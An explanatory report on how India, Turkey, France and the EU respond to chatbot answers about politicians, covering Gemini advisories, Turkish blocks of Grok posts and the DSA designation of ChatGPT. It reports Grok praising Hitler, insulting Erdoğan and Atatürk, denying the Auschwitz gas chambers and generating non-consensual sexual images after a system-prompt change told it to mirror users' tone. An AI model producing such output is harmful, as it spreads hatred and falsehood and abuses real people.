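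It was also unclear who had to comply. The first advisory was addressed to "intermediaries or platforms", and Indian law does not define "platforms". On 4 March, Chandrasekhar wrote on X that the advisory applied only to "significant platforms" and not to startups. According to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, the ministry had sent it to eight recipients, including Google for Gemini and Microsoft for OpenAI's models. The others were social networks and messaging services.

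The focus on large companies spared some domestic products. The Internet Governance Project observed that Krutrim, a new Indian chatbot, also gave answers full of errors and fabrications but got much less attention than Gemini. This fits the view that the government cared more about foreign companies' political answers than about reliability, although Krutrim also had far less public exposure.

### Does an advisory bind anyone?

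Chandrasekhar defended the permission requirement mainly on two grounds. He said that nobody sells cars or microprocessors straight from the laboratory, so AI should also face rigorous checks before the public uses it. He also called permission, labels and consent an "insurance policy" for companies that consumers might otherwise sue. By his account, companies were already subject to criminal law and could lose their safe harbour, and the advisory offered them a way to reduce that risk.

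Sinha argues that an advisory can only explain existing law. The advisory cited no provision that let the ministry demand approval, and it is equally unclear what law would let the ministry protect a company that had obtained approval. Mishi Choudhary, a lawyer quoted by The Wire, made a similar point about lawsuits between private parties, in which the state has no role. Sinha also asks why the government denied permission to startups if it was a benefit. Companies also couldn't tell whether their models were "under-tested" or "unreliable", because no law defines either word and, as Tripathy adds, India had no testing standard or approval procedure.

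The critics were right about the permission requirement, and the government more or less conceded the point. JSA's *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) reports that both of the ministry's ministers confirmed that the first advisory was not binding. But Tripathy argues that much of the second advisory restates Rule 3, so a company that ignores it may break the rule even if the advisory is not binding. That argument works for the clause on unlawful content but not for bias, which Rule 3 never mentions.

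Commentators also disagree about what the reversal shows about Indian policy. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, sees it as evidence that the government corrects its mistakes quickly. However, an official told the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, that the first advisory was not MeitY's own idea and that another agency had influenced it. According to Carnegie, the ministry prefers light regulation and other factions want more regulation. The replacement advisory was still in force when Carnegie published in November 2024.

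Before 2026, ignoring an advisory carried little direct legal risk. No rule made compliance a condition of safe harbour, and platforms could contest an advisory or delay complying without consequence, according to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026).

### What Google changed

On 12 March 2024, between the two advisories, Google announced in *Supporting the 2024 Indian General Election* (2024) that it had begun to restrict the election-related questions Gemini would answer. It described this as a precaution and did not mention the minister. According to Rediff (2024), the restrictions covered questions about candidates, parties, election results and specific office holders.

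TechCrunch tested the change and found that Gemini now responded to questions about a party or politician with a preset message, which said it was still learning how to answer and recommended Google Search. Some misspelled questions still received normal answers. This suggests a filter that matches names and keywords, since a change to the model itself would probably have affected misspelled questions too.

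Despite the timing, Google probably would have limited Gemini before India's general election even without the minister's pressure, though the dispute may have affected how soon or how strictly it did so. Gemini had already sent the user who asked about Trump to Google Search in February, before the advisory, and Google described the Indian measures as building on its election work elsewhere. Google never explained what it had "addressed" in the days after the original answer.

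Whatever the cause, the restriction ended the unequal treatment that had started the row, because Modi's critics and supporters now got the same non-answer. But Indian voters could no longer use Gemini to ask about any candidate's record, even when no reading of Rule 3(1)(b) would prohibit the question.

### Grok and the takedown notices

In March 2025 Grok began replying to Indian users on X in colloquial Hindi, sometimes with abuse, and gave blunt answers about Modi and other politicians. Ministry officials told reporters they were in touch with X to find out why, but had not sent it a notice. Their public remarks focused on the slang and abuse, so it is hard to know how much the political answers troubled them.

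Because Grok's replies were public posts, officials could target them under Section 79(3)(b) of the IT Act. If the government notifies an intermediary that material is serving an unlawful purpose, the intermediary must remove it promptly or lose its safe harbour for that material. Officials send many of these notices through an online portal called Sahyog.

X had challenged this system in the Karnataka High Court earlier that month. According to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*, X argues that Section 79(3)(b) does not allow individual officers to order blocking, and that the government must use Section 69A, a separate power with procedural safeguards. In Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026), the Internet Freedom Foundation describes the Sahyog route as simpler and faster than Section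 69A, without hearings, review by an independent committee or public disclosure.

Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed X's challenge in September 2025. He held, among other things, that X, as a foreign company, could not invoke the constitutional right to free speech, which belongs only to citizens. The same reasoning would apply to most of the companies whose chatbots Indians use. Indian users and publishers can still make the free speech argument, so the cases brought by the comedian Kunal Kamra and DigiPub, an association of digital news outlets, matter more.

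X and DigiPub appealed, but the courts have not settled the matter. On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court halted four cases in the Karnataka and Bombay high courts while it considered the government's request that it hear them itself. The government wants the Supreme Court to decide whether Section 79(3)(b) is constitutional, according to Hindustan Times' *SC stays pleas in HCs against Sahyog portal* (2026). On 11 September the Bombay court adjourned Kamra's petition indefinitely, Benwal reports in *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* (2026).

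The Supreme Court's order stopped the challenges, but the notices continued. *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* (Singh, 2026) describes two that police sent about posts by the freelance journalist Sachin Gupta. One post showed a Hindu activist announcing that he would perform a ritual at an Islamic seminary, and the other showed pilgrims blocking a highway. Gupta said that police inspectors had sent both notices, and that the inspectors' superiors told him they knew nothing about either one. If he is right, the notices are hard to reconcile with an October 2025 rule change that limited the power to send them, within the police, to much more senior officers.

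Singh also reports that Meta restricted more than 41,000 pieces of content in India between July and December 2025, nearly three times as many as a year earlier. That total covers many kinds of material, so it does not measure how much political speech Meta restricted. The notices Singh describes concern posts by people, not answers by chatbots.

### Rules for deepfakes that also reach politics

India's most forceful action against Grok concerned sexualised images, not political answers. In January 2026, after users had made Grok produce such images of women without their consent, the ministry ordered X to stop this and report back within 72 hours. The order was meant to protect the women pictured, so it is weak evidence of how the government would treat a rude answer about a minister.

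The February 2026 amendments to the IT Rules were also mainly about fabricated media. They require labels on synthetic content, defined as realistic audio, images or video. A typed answer about Modi falls outside that definition. In its 2024 advisories, the ministry had asked companies to mark synthetic text as well.

The same amendments also cut the deadline for removing unlawful material, not just deepfakes, from 36 hours to 3 after an order or notice. In 36 hours, a company can ask a lawyer whether a post about a politician is really unlawful, but in three it will often have time only to remove the post and consider the question later, if at all. The shorter deadline is much easier to defend for sexual images, which can do serious harm within hours, than for criticism of a government.

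In Gujarat, a public interest petition about deepfakes has a similar spillover. In August 2026 X asked the state's High Court to modify a direction to join the Sahyog portal, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026). Once X has joined, officials can use the portal to send it notices about any subject, not only deepfakes.

### Making advisories binding

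On 30 March 2026 the ministry published another draft amendment. MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026) proposed a new Rule 3(4), which would require intermediaries to comply with the ministry's advisories, clarifications, directions, codes of practice and similar documents. Compliance would become part of due diligence under Section 79. A company that ignored an advisory like those of March 2024 would risk losing its safe harbour, which would largely end the dispute over whether such advisories are binding.

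The ministry says the change would strengthen compliance with instructions it already issues. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* disputes that the amendments are merely clarifying and procedural, and warns of more censorship and weaker due process. SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights organisation, objects that the ministry could avoid parliamentary scrutiny. The government must lay formal rules under the IT Act before Parliament for thirty days, but it can issue an advisory without doing so.

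The draft might leave companies better off in one respect. The law firm JSA (2026) points out that it requires the ministry's directions to be consistent with the IT Act and the IT Rules, so a company could challenge an excessive direction in a High Court. The bias clause of March 2024 would be an obvious one to challenge, because the rules do not mention bias. A binding instruction is also easier to challenge than an unclear letter with no stated legal effect. Still, while it waited for a judgment, the company would have to comply or risk its safe harbour.

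### If a chatbot gave the same answer today

If Gemini gave the same answer about Modi in a private chat, the ministry would have no public post to order taken down. The ministry could again accuse Google publicly and ask for an explanation. If it adopts Rule 3(4), it could also issue an advisory on how chatbots should answer questions about political leaders and treat compliance as a condition of safe harbour.

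That threat would matter more to some companies than others. A developer that offers only a chatbot may have no safe harbour for its model's answers to lose, so the government would need to show that the answer itself was an offence. Google, Meta and X also run services that carry huge amounts of other people's speech, and those services depend on Section 79. It is unclear whether a failure of diligence in a chatbot could weaken a company's protection for its other services, but a cautious legal department would not want to take that risk over one answer about Modi.

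If Grok gave the answer in a public reply on X, officials could send a notice through Sahyog, and X would have three hours to remove the reply. The notice would cover only that reply, so to avoid more notices, X would have to filter Grok's answers to similar questions in India or ask xAI to change how Grok behaves, even if no official ordered either step.

The government could also try to block an entire chatbot under Section 69A, the power it used against TikTok in 2020, but it would need grounds such as national security, India's sovereignty or public order. A chatbot's statement that some experts consider a prime minister's policies fascist doesn't easily fit any of these.

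## What happens when a chatbot insults a head of state?

India's minister accused Gemini of breaking the criminal code but never named an offence. Turkey has a law that applies more directly, which makes it a crime to insult the president. In July 2025, after Grok produced obscene posts about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, prosecutors in Ankara opened a criminal investigation into the chatbot, and a court blocked about 50 of its posts.

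### What went wrong with Grok

xAI changed Grok's system prompt over the weekend of 5 and 6 July. One new line told it not to avoid "making claims which are politically incorrect, as long as they are well substantiated", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). On Tuesday 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts on X. Some of its Nazi references appeared without any request for them, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports.

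The news site bianet reports in *Turkish prosecutors investigate X's Grok AI after offensive content targeting Erdoğan, Atatürk* that users in Turkey prompted Grok for profanity about politicians and celebrities. Grok replied with vulgar messages about Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and the mothers and wives of people it named. Prosecutors also objected to remarks about the Prophet Muhammad.

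xAI apologised late on 11 July and blamed a separate code update, which had gone live at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July and run for 16 hours. By xAI's account, the update accidentally brought back old instructions. Its engineers ran experiments to find out which lines had done the damage, and Engadget lists the three they identified:

- Grok should tell it like it is, without fear of offending people who are politically correct.
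- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

Together, xAI said, these lines made Grok follow the tone of earlier posts in a thread, hate speech included, when it should have refused.

This explanation fits the Turkish posts well, since a user who asked for an insult in crude language would get a crude reply. The line about politically incorrect claims, which many news reports blamed, probably mattered less. xAI removed it on 8 July, but the revised prompt includes a stricter version and asks for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply"*. xAI would probably not have included that version if its tests had identified the line as the cause. But xAI ran those tests itself, and The Decoder notes that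 the company discloses little about how it trains Grok.

xAI responded by pausing Grok's text replies, deleting some of the posts, removing the old code and publishing the new system prompt. Poland complained to the European Commission about the same episode.

The faulty update ran from about 9 am on 8 July to 1 am on 9 July, Turkish time. The Turkish court ruled later on 9 July, so xAI had probably stopped the abuse by then, and the order affected only the posts that were still online.

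### The order of 9 July

The Ankara chief prosecutor's office opened the investigation on its own initiative. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye launches probe into AI chatbot Grok over hateful content*, the suspected offences are insulting Atatürk's memory, defaming the president, and publicly denigrating religious values. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* reports penalties of up to four years in prison.

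The prosecutor also asked Ankara's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace to restrict access. This one-judge court handles matters such as detention and blocking. The judge agreed on 9 July and sent the order to the telecommunications regulator, BTK, to enforce.

Although the investigation concerned insults, the blocking order relied on national security and public order, which are grounds for blocking under Article 8/A of Law No. 5651, Turkey's main internet law. Article 8 separately lists the crimes that can justify a block. Ordinary insult was not on that list in 2025; *Amendment Proposal Regarding AI Systems In Türkiye* (Yalçın, 2025) describes a bill that would add it. This may explain why the judge used the broader grounds, which also allowed the court to block the posts without deciding whether anybody had committed a crime.

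Several outlets reported that Turkey had banned Grok nationwide, including Digital Watch in *Grok AI chatbot suspended in Turkey following court order* and bianet in *Turkish court orders ban on Grok over profane responses*, though bianet noted that Grok still worked in Turkey. The transport and infrastructure minister, Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, said on the day that there was no total ban, but that Turkey would impose one if necessary. He said the government had sent X more than 50 requests to take down specific content. Yaman Akdeniz, a law professor in Istanbul who tracks online censorship, also put the number of posts at about 50.

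In September 2025, bianet mentioned an unenforced July order against Grok as a whole, separate from the one covering the 50 posts. If such an order exists, it has had no practical effect.

X deleted some of the 50 posts and hid others from users in Turkey. xAI was removing offensive posts at the time anyway, so the deletions don't show that Turkey's order changed what people elsewhere could read. It is also unclear whether xAI changed how Grok answers users in Turkey specifically. When Global Voices asked Grok about the ruling for *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok*, Grok answered that it was still available to those users, "just with a bit more caution", but a chatbot's description of its own settings is poor evidence.

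### The order against Grok's account

In September 2025 the Freedom of Expression Association (İFÖD), a Turkish group that monitors blocking orders, announced that a court had ordered Grok's entire X account blocked. The order again cited Article 8/A. İFÖD could not say which court had issued it.

If X had complied, people in Turkey could still have tagged Grok under a post but would not have seen its reply. According to Sultanli (2025), in *Grok’s X account has been blocked in Turkey*, they could still have used Grok's website, its mobile app and the private chat window inside X. The order would therefore have removed Grok from public argument in Turkey but not from private conversations.

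X did not comply. The account was still visible in Turkey in mid-September 2025, and nobody had enforced the order by August 2026, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* (2026). The court had also sent its order to internet providers, but they can't see which account somebody is reading on an encrypted site like X, so they could hide Grok's account only by blocking X altogether.

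X does not usually resist Turkey's demands like this. In May 2025 it hid the account of Ekrem İmamoğlu, the jailed mayor of Istanbul and Erdoğan's main rival, and it restricted hundreds of accounts during the protests over his arrest, according to Al-Monitor's *In first AI crackdown, Turkey blocks access to some Grok content* (2025). In August 2026 it also hid İmamoğlu's campaign account. X said that Turkish law required this and that it was challenging the order in court, according to Reuters' *X says Turkish court ordered block of Istanbul Mayor Imamoglu’s candidacy account* (2026).

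So X hid an opposition candidate's account while it fought the order, but left its own chatbot's account up. X may have had a commercial motive, since Grok's replies are a feature of the platform, or Turkish officials may not have insisted after the abuse stopped. Neither side seems to have explained the difference.

### Who could be charged?

Strictly speaking, Grok cannot be prosecuted in Turkey, although one of X's lawyers there, Gönenç Gürkaynak, wrote that he had never imagined it might "face direct criminal prosecution and have to defend itself". Yurtsever (2025), in *Regulating AI Speech In Turkey*, points out that AI systems are not legal persons, so a court cannot put one on trial. Insult also requires intent, and Güngör's article on AI and criminal liability, *Yapay Zekânın Suç Potansiyelinin Değerlendirilmesi*, restates the general principle that there can be no punishment without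 fault. A prosecutor therefore has to find a human who was at fault.

The user is the most likely person to be prosecuted. Someone who tells Grok to swear at Erdoğan clearly wants an insult, and on X the request is usually a public post, so prosecutors can see who made it. But the case would be weakened by the fact that Grok wrote the words and they appeared under its name. It would be weaker still against someone who asked an ordinary question about Erdoğan and got abuse in return.

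xAI's engineers are a harder target. They wrote the instruction to match a user's tone, but there is no sign that any of them meant to insult the Turkish president or knew about the replies before they appeared. Walters and Starbuck faced much the same problem with actual malice in their American libel suits. A prosecutor would have a better argument if employees had learned of the insults and chosen to leave them up, but xAI had begun deleting offensive posts within a day.

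That leaves X, which published the replies. Yurtsever argues that Turkish authorities treated Grok's output as ordinary published content and intervened where it was distributed. Blocking suits this approach because it requires no defendant, so the state does not have to find an engineer in California, prove intent or collect a fine from a company with no assets in Turkey.

The investigation does not seem to have led to charges against anyone, and its outcome is not public.

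A bill introduced in November 2025 would fill the gap. Under the text Yalçın quotes, a user who directs an AI system to commit a crime would count as the perpetrator. The penalty for developers would increase by half if the way they built or trained the system "enables" the crime. Halil Öztürk, an MP from a party allied with Erdoğan's, proposed similar rules for users a couple of months earlier, according to Dusun-Think's *Artificial intelligence regulation submitted to Parliament* (2025).

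The rule for users is fairly clear when somebody requests an insult outright, but the rule for developers is much less clear. It increases a penalty without defining when a developer has committed an offence or whether intent is required. Any general-purpose model that can write a rude poem arguably "enables" an insult to the president, so the safest design for a developer would refuse every request for harsh words about him, including satire and ordinary criticism.

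The bill would also give companies six hours to remove AI output that violates personal rights or endangers public security, and would make developers jointly responsible for removing it. BTK could order urgent blocks on AI content that threatens public order or election security, with fines of up to 10 million liras (about €204,500).

*Turkiye*, an entry in the legislative tracker Digital Policy Alert, lists the bill as under deliberation. The government's own plans look narrower. A judicial reform package that the justice ministry was preparing in November 2026 would require labels on AI-generated content and toughen the law on deepfakes used for fraud. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye considers labeling requirements for AI-generated content* mentions no plan to make insult by chatbot an offence.

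### Dignity and free expression

The Turkish government says the law on insulting the president protects the dignity of the office. It also cites public order to justify the blocks. Both arguments are about as strong as they can be for the July posts. Obscenities about a politician's mother add nothing to a debate about his record, many Turks found the remarks about Atatürk and the Prophet deeply offensive, and the court did not block the rest of Grok.

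But the insult law itself has poor standing in human rights law. The UN Human Rights Committee has expressed concern about such laws in general, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey over this one in *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021). Police had arrested Şorli over two Facebook posts containing a caricature and a photograph of Erdoğan with satirical and critical comments. A Turkish court gave him a suspended sentence of 11 months and 20 days.

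The European court found that Turkey had violated his freedom of expression. It held that nothing justified his detention or a criminal penalty, and that such a penalty "inevitably had a chilling effect" on people's willingness to speak about public matters (Cyprus Mail, *Top European court says Turkey should change law on insulting president*, 2021). By then Turkey had prosecuted tens of thousands of people under the law, Article 299 of the Penal Code. The judges also objected to the law itself, because it protects the president more than other people. They said Turkey should amend it (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, 2022).

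The judgment would count heavily against prosecuting a user who had asked Grok for a joke about Erdoğan. It is less relevant to blocking Grok's posts, because Şorli faced prison and a block punishes nobody, and because his posts were closer to political criticism than most of what Grok wrote. The block's stated reason is its weak point. Under the UN standard, a state has to show a direct and immediate connection between the words and the threat, and it is hard to see how vulgar replies from a chatbot endangered national security.

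In 2016, Turkey's Constitutional Court upheld the offence of insulting the president, and a ten-year ban then prevented it from reviewing the provision again. *İfade Özgürlüğüne Dair Uluslararası Standartlar ve Cumhurbaşkanına Hakaret Suçu* (2024), an article in Trabzon University's law journal, predicts that the court will strike the offence down when the ban ends, which should be around the end of 2026.

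### From insults to allegations

Courts have since used the same grounds against Grok posts that insulted nobody. According to Stockholm Center for Freedom, the press freedom monitor Expression Interrupted counted at least 12 blocked posts in four cases, all about the conduct of officials, politicians or public institutions. The monitor's count appears to leave out the July order, which the table includes.

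| Date of block | Grok posts | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 4 | A deputy minister's relative said to have got a civil service job without the required exam |
| July 2025 | About 50 | Insults to Erdoğan, Atatürk and religious values |
| December 2025 | 3 | Alleged stock market manipulation involving another deputy minister |
| March 2026 | 3 | Alleged irregularities in an appointment at a state university |
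| August 2026 | 2 | Alleged fake diplomas at a university linked to the wife of a pro-government MP |

If the first date is right, Turkey blocked Grok posts five months before the order that Akdeniz and most news reports called the first.

The allegations may be false, and a person falsely accused of corruption has an interest in getting the accusation taken down. But the usual remedy is a defamation claim, in which a court can examine whether the accusation is true, while an order based on national security restricts the statement without addressing its truth.

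These orders were not mainly about AI either. The one from December 2025 covered 177 news reports and social media posts, including posts by an opposition MP who had asked about the share dealings, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Grok-generated posts along with 177 news reports blocked by Turkish court*. Grok summarises what people have published, so a court trying to remove a story from the internet also targets Grok's version of it.

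Turkey has since issued far more blocking orders. bianet's *Turkey blocked more X accounts in the past three months* (2026) reports that the authorities ordered blocks on at least 4,947 X accounts between September and November 2026, more than İFÖD had recorded under Article 8/A in over a decade. The accounts included those of journalists and LGBTI+ groups. Associated Press' *Rights groups urge social media platforms to resist Turkish orders* (2026) reports that 21 organisations urged X and other networks in October to resist the orders, while the government cited public safety.

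Faruk Çayır, a Turkish lawyer, worries that the authorities will go beyond individual posts and try to stop AI systems from answering questions on certain subjects, which he calls preventive censorship. Article 8/A orders have so far worked poorly for that purpose because, like India's takedown notices, they don't stop Grok from answering the next user who asks the same question.

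## What do European rules require when a chatbot denies the Holocaust or abuses a minority?

In the European Union, two bodies of law apply to false or abusive answers like Grok's. Each member state's criminal law determines which statements are illegal. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large online services to address illegal statements and wider risks, including those created by lawful statements. French prosecutors are using criminal law against the companies behind Grok, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, is using the DSA.

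### Grok's post about Auschwitz

In November 2025 Grok told a user on X in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were designed for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus", not for mass murder. Holocaust deniers have long made this claim. According to the Associated Press, the reply spread widely, and the Auschwitz Memorial objected on X that it distorted history and broke the platform's rules.

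Grok wrote in later posts that its reply had been wrong and had been deleted, and it pointed to the evidence that the gas chambers killed more than a million people. X added no explanation. When Associated Press reporters asked Grok about Auschwitz that week, its answers appeared accurate, so denial was probably not its usual response.

By then several French ministers, including Industry Minister Roland Lescure, had reported the posts to the Paris prosecutor under a rule that requires public officials to flag possible crimes. They called the content "manifestly illicit". French authorities also sent it to a police platform for illegal online material and alerted the country's digital regulator to possible breaches of the DSA. Two rights groups, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme and SOS Racisme, filed a criminal complaint accusing Grok and X of contesting crimes against humanity.

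### What French law forbids

France has punished denial of Nazi crimes since the Gayssot Act of 1990. The offence covers denying that those crimes happened or that they were genocidal, and a claim that the gas chambers were used only for disinfection fits it closely. The ministers also suggested that the posts could be racially motivated defamation. French law separately punishes incitement to racial hatred, so abuse of a minority can be a crime even if it makes no claim about history.

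Although the UN Human Rights Committee objects to laws about historical opinions, it found in 1996 that France had not violated the Covenant by convicting Robert Faurisson, an academic who denied the gas chambers, because his statements were likely to strengthen antisemitism. Restricting a chatbot is somewhat easier to justify than convicting Faurisson, since no person loses the freedom to express a belief. Users have a right to seek information, but a false account of Auschwitz does little to serve that right.

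Holocaust denial is also one of the easier offences for a developer to avoid. The facts are well documented, so a model that gets the history right complies with French law and loses nothing in countries where denial is legal. It is harder to handle requests from people who want denialist or Nazi rhetoric without endorsing it, such as a teacher who wants a list of deniers' arguments to rebut in class or a novelist who wants a speech for a Nazi character. A filter that blocks every mention of disinfection and gas chambers would block both requests.

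Factual accuracy helps less with abuse of living people than with Holocaust denial. Whether a joke or a generalisation about Muslims or Roma incites hatred depends on its wording, its audience and the country's law.

### The French investigation of X

The Paris prosecutor's office added Grok's posts to an existing investigation of X and said it would also examine how the AI worked. It had opened the investigation in January 2025 after a French lawmaker alleged that X's algorithms were biased, amid concern about foreign interference in French politics. It expanded the investigation again in early 2026, after users made Grok produce sexualised images of women and children.

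On 3 February 2026 prosecutors searched X's offices in Paris, with support from Europol, the EU's police agency. The suspected offences included complicity in spreading sexual images of children, denial of crimes against humanity, and manipulation of a data processing system, according to *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* (Corbet, 2026). Prosecutors summoned Elon Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive until July 2025, to voluntary interviews on 20 April.

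Musk did not attend. The interviews would have let executives give their side and describe any "compliance measures they plan to implement", according to *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X* (Turki, 2026). The prosecutors had also said their ultimate aim was to make X comply with French law, so they seem to have wanted changes to the service as well as, or perhaps more than, a conviction over one post.

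In May the prosecutor's office passed the case to investigating judges. It asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies (X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings) under formal investigation, as Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports. In France a formal investigation is a step towards a possible trial, not a finding of guilt. The judges can summon suspects to place them under formal investigation or, if they don't appear, issue a warrant that has the same effect.

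Musk was apparently not yet under formal investigation in late August 2026. Noude (2026) reports in *Elon Musk* that Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was calling for one at the time in a forthcoming book about her confrontation with him. No court has ruled on whether Grok's post was a crime or, if it was, who committed it.

Musk called the investigation "politically motivated" in July 2025, and X later described the searches as "politicized" and "abusive". Some facts support this complaint. The case started with a politician's worries about X's influence on politics. On the day of the search, the prosecutor's office announced that it was leaving X and asked its followers to join it on other networks. The suspect's lawyers could also point out that a prosecutor has published a book about him while judges are still considering his case.

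But Musk made his remark four months before Grok's post about Auschwitz, so he was answering the accusations about algorithms. The complaint is weaker against the denial allegation, because the offence is older than X, applies whatever the speaker's politics, and covers a statement that Grok withdrew. Judges, not the prosecutors X accuses of bias, also now make the decision about formal investigation.

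### Poland's complaint

Poland objected to crude remarks Grok made about Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk, during the July 2025 episode. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the digital affairs minister, said Poland would report Grok to the European Commission, which could investigate and possibly fine X. He argued that freedom of speech belongs to people, not to artificial intelligence.

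Gawkowski was right about Grok, though its users' free expression is at stake. They gain little from obscenities about Tusk, but a rule against insulting ministers would raise the same problems as Turkey's law against insulting the president.

The DSA offers no special protection for politicians. It treats content as illegal only if it breaks EU law or the law of a member state, and insulting a prime minister is not automatically a crime. Poland's better argument was about the faulty update behind the abuse, which xAI had apparently released without proper testing, because the DSA covers that kind of failure more directly than it covers individual insults.

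### The DSA's duties on large services

The DSA's strictest tier applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. Under Article 34, these companies must assess each year the "systemic risks" that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must also do so before launching a function that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

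| Risk the company must assess | Example involving a chatbot | Can it arise from lawful answers alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of illegal content | Public replies in French that deny the Holocaust | No |
| Harm to fundamental rights, including free expression, media pluralism and non-discrimination | Answers that demean Roma users, or refusals to discuss a legal party | Yes |
| Harm to civic discourse, elections or public security | Wrong dates for voting | Yes |
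| Harm to minors, public health or well-being, and gender-based violence | Advice that worsens a teenager's eating disorder | Yes |

Article 35 requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found. For a chatbot, these might include more testing before release, changes to post-training, better sources for election questions, or more staff to handle complaints. The company must also consider how its measures affect fundamental rights, including free expression, so a chatbot that refuses too much can create a risk under the same law.

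A company can comply with these duties even if its chatbot occasionally says something criminal, as long as it assessed the danger and took sensible steps to reduce it. If it never made the assessment, it can be in breach even without proof that any answer was illegal.

In April 2024, the Commission issued guidelines on protecting elections under the DSA. According to Stanusch and colleagues, the Commission identified both the creation and the spread of AI-generated content as sources of systemic risk, and called on very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce that risk.

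### The Commission's Grok case

In September 2025 the Commission sent X questions about the antisemitic posts Grok had written that summer. After the Auschwitz post, the Commission said it was in contact with the company and called some of Grok's output "appalling". It has not announced a decision on the summer posts or the Auschwitz post.

Formal proceedings came only after the sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced three million of them in 11 days. On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it will examine two duties:

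- X had to assess and mitigate systemic risks from Grok, including illegal content, gender-based violence, and serious harm to physical and mental well-being.
- X had to send the Commission a separate risk report on Grok's functions before releasing any with a critical impact on the platform's risks.

Holocaust denial is illegal content in France and several other member states, so the investigation could in principle cover it. But the Commission's announcement names only sexual images as an example. These are a much easier case because few people defend a right to make sexual images of children, while a ruling on political answers would start a much larger argument about speech.

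The evidence suggests that X may have breached its duty to assess risks. It had published three annual risk reports by December 2026, and none of them mentioned Grok as a risk, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. X could argue that Grok was a separate product from another company, but Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that each of Grok's three variants was either part of X's service or a "related system", which Article 34 also covers. If she is right, leaving Grok out of the reports could be a breach in itself, regardless of what Grok wrote about Auschwitz.

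Her account of the risk reports also shows how little a company's assessment of its own risks can reveal. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classified its spread as a "low risk item". A company that rated that danger so low might not have said much about antisemitism even if its report had covered Grok.

The Commission can order changes while it investigates, or accept commitments from X and close the case (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). By 3 December 2026 it had reached no result. Its case against the online marketplace Temu took longer, from the opening of proceedings in October 2024 to a fine in May 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). At the same pace, a decision on Grok would come around August 2027, about two years after the antisemitic posts that prompted the Commission's first questions.

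National courts can act on a single statement much faster than is possible through a criminal case or the DSA. The Hamburg court issued its order against xAI within seven weeks of Grok's post about Campact.

### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

Grok falls under the DSA's strictest tier because it is built into X. ChatGPT is not part of a social network, so the Commission had to decide what kind of service it was. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated it a very large online search engine (VLOSE). Until then, the category had contained only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing.

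OpenAI declared an average of 159.1 million monthly ChatGPT users in the EU, up from 120.4 million in October 2025 and about three and a half times the 45 million threshold. The Commission publishes OpenAI's figures without endorsing the method behind them. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the figures count only people who used ChatGPT's search function, so the total audience is larger.

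The harder question was whether a service that composes its own answers is a search engine. Article 3(j) of the DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people enter queries to search, in principle, all websites, and that returns results "in any format" in which they can find related information. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* argues that ChatGPT qualifies as a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts, including by searching the web.

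The words "in any format" help the Commission considerably, because a paragraph with links is a format. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued for this reading six months earlier, on the grounds that ChatGPT does the same job for users as a search engine and that excluding it would put form above function. The word "intermediary" is harder to apply to ChatGPT. The article argues that it fits because ChatGPT stores user feedback, which the article counts as hosting. This argument is weak, since many services that nobody would call intermediaries store feedback too.

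The alternative was to call ChatGPT an online platform, like Facebook or Reddit. The DSA reserves that category for services that spread their users' content to the public, and most ChatGPT conversations are private. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that calling it a platform would also have suggested that its answers were other people's material, which could have strengthened a claim to safe harbour. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, describe ChatGPT as partly a search engine and partly a platform.

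A Commission official told Agence Europe that ChatGPT is like a search engine because it can direct people to a website, but that the conclusion would have been different if it were part of a social network, as Grok is (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*). Two chatbots that give the same answer about Auschwitz can therefore fall under the DSA on different grounds, one as a search engine and the other as part of a social network.

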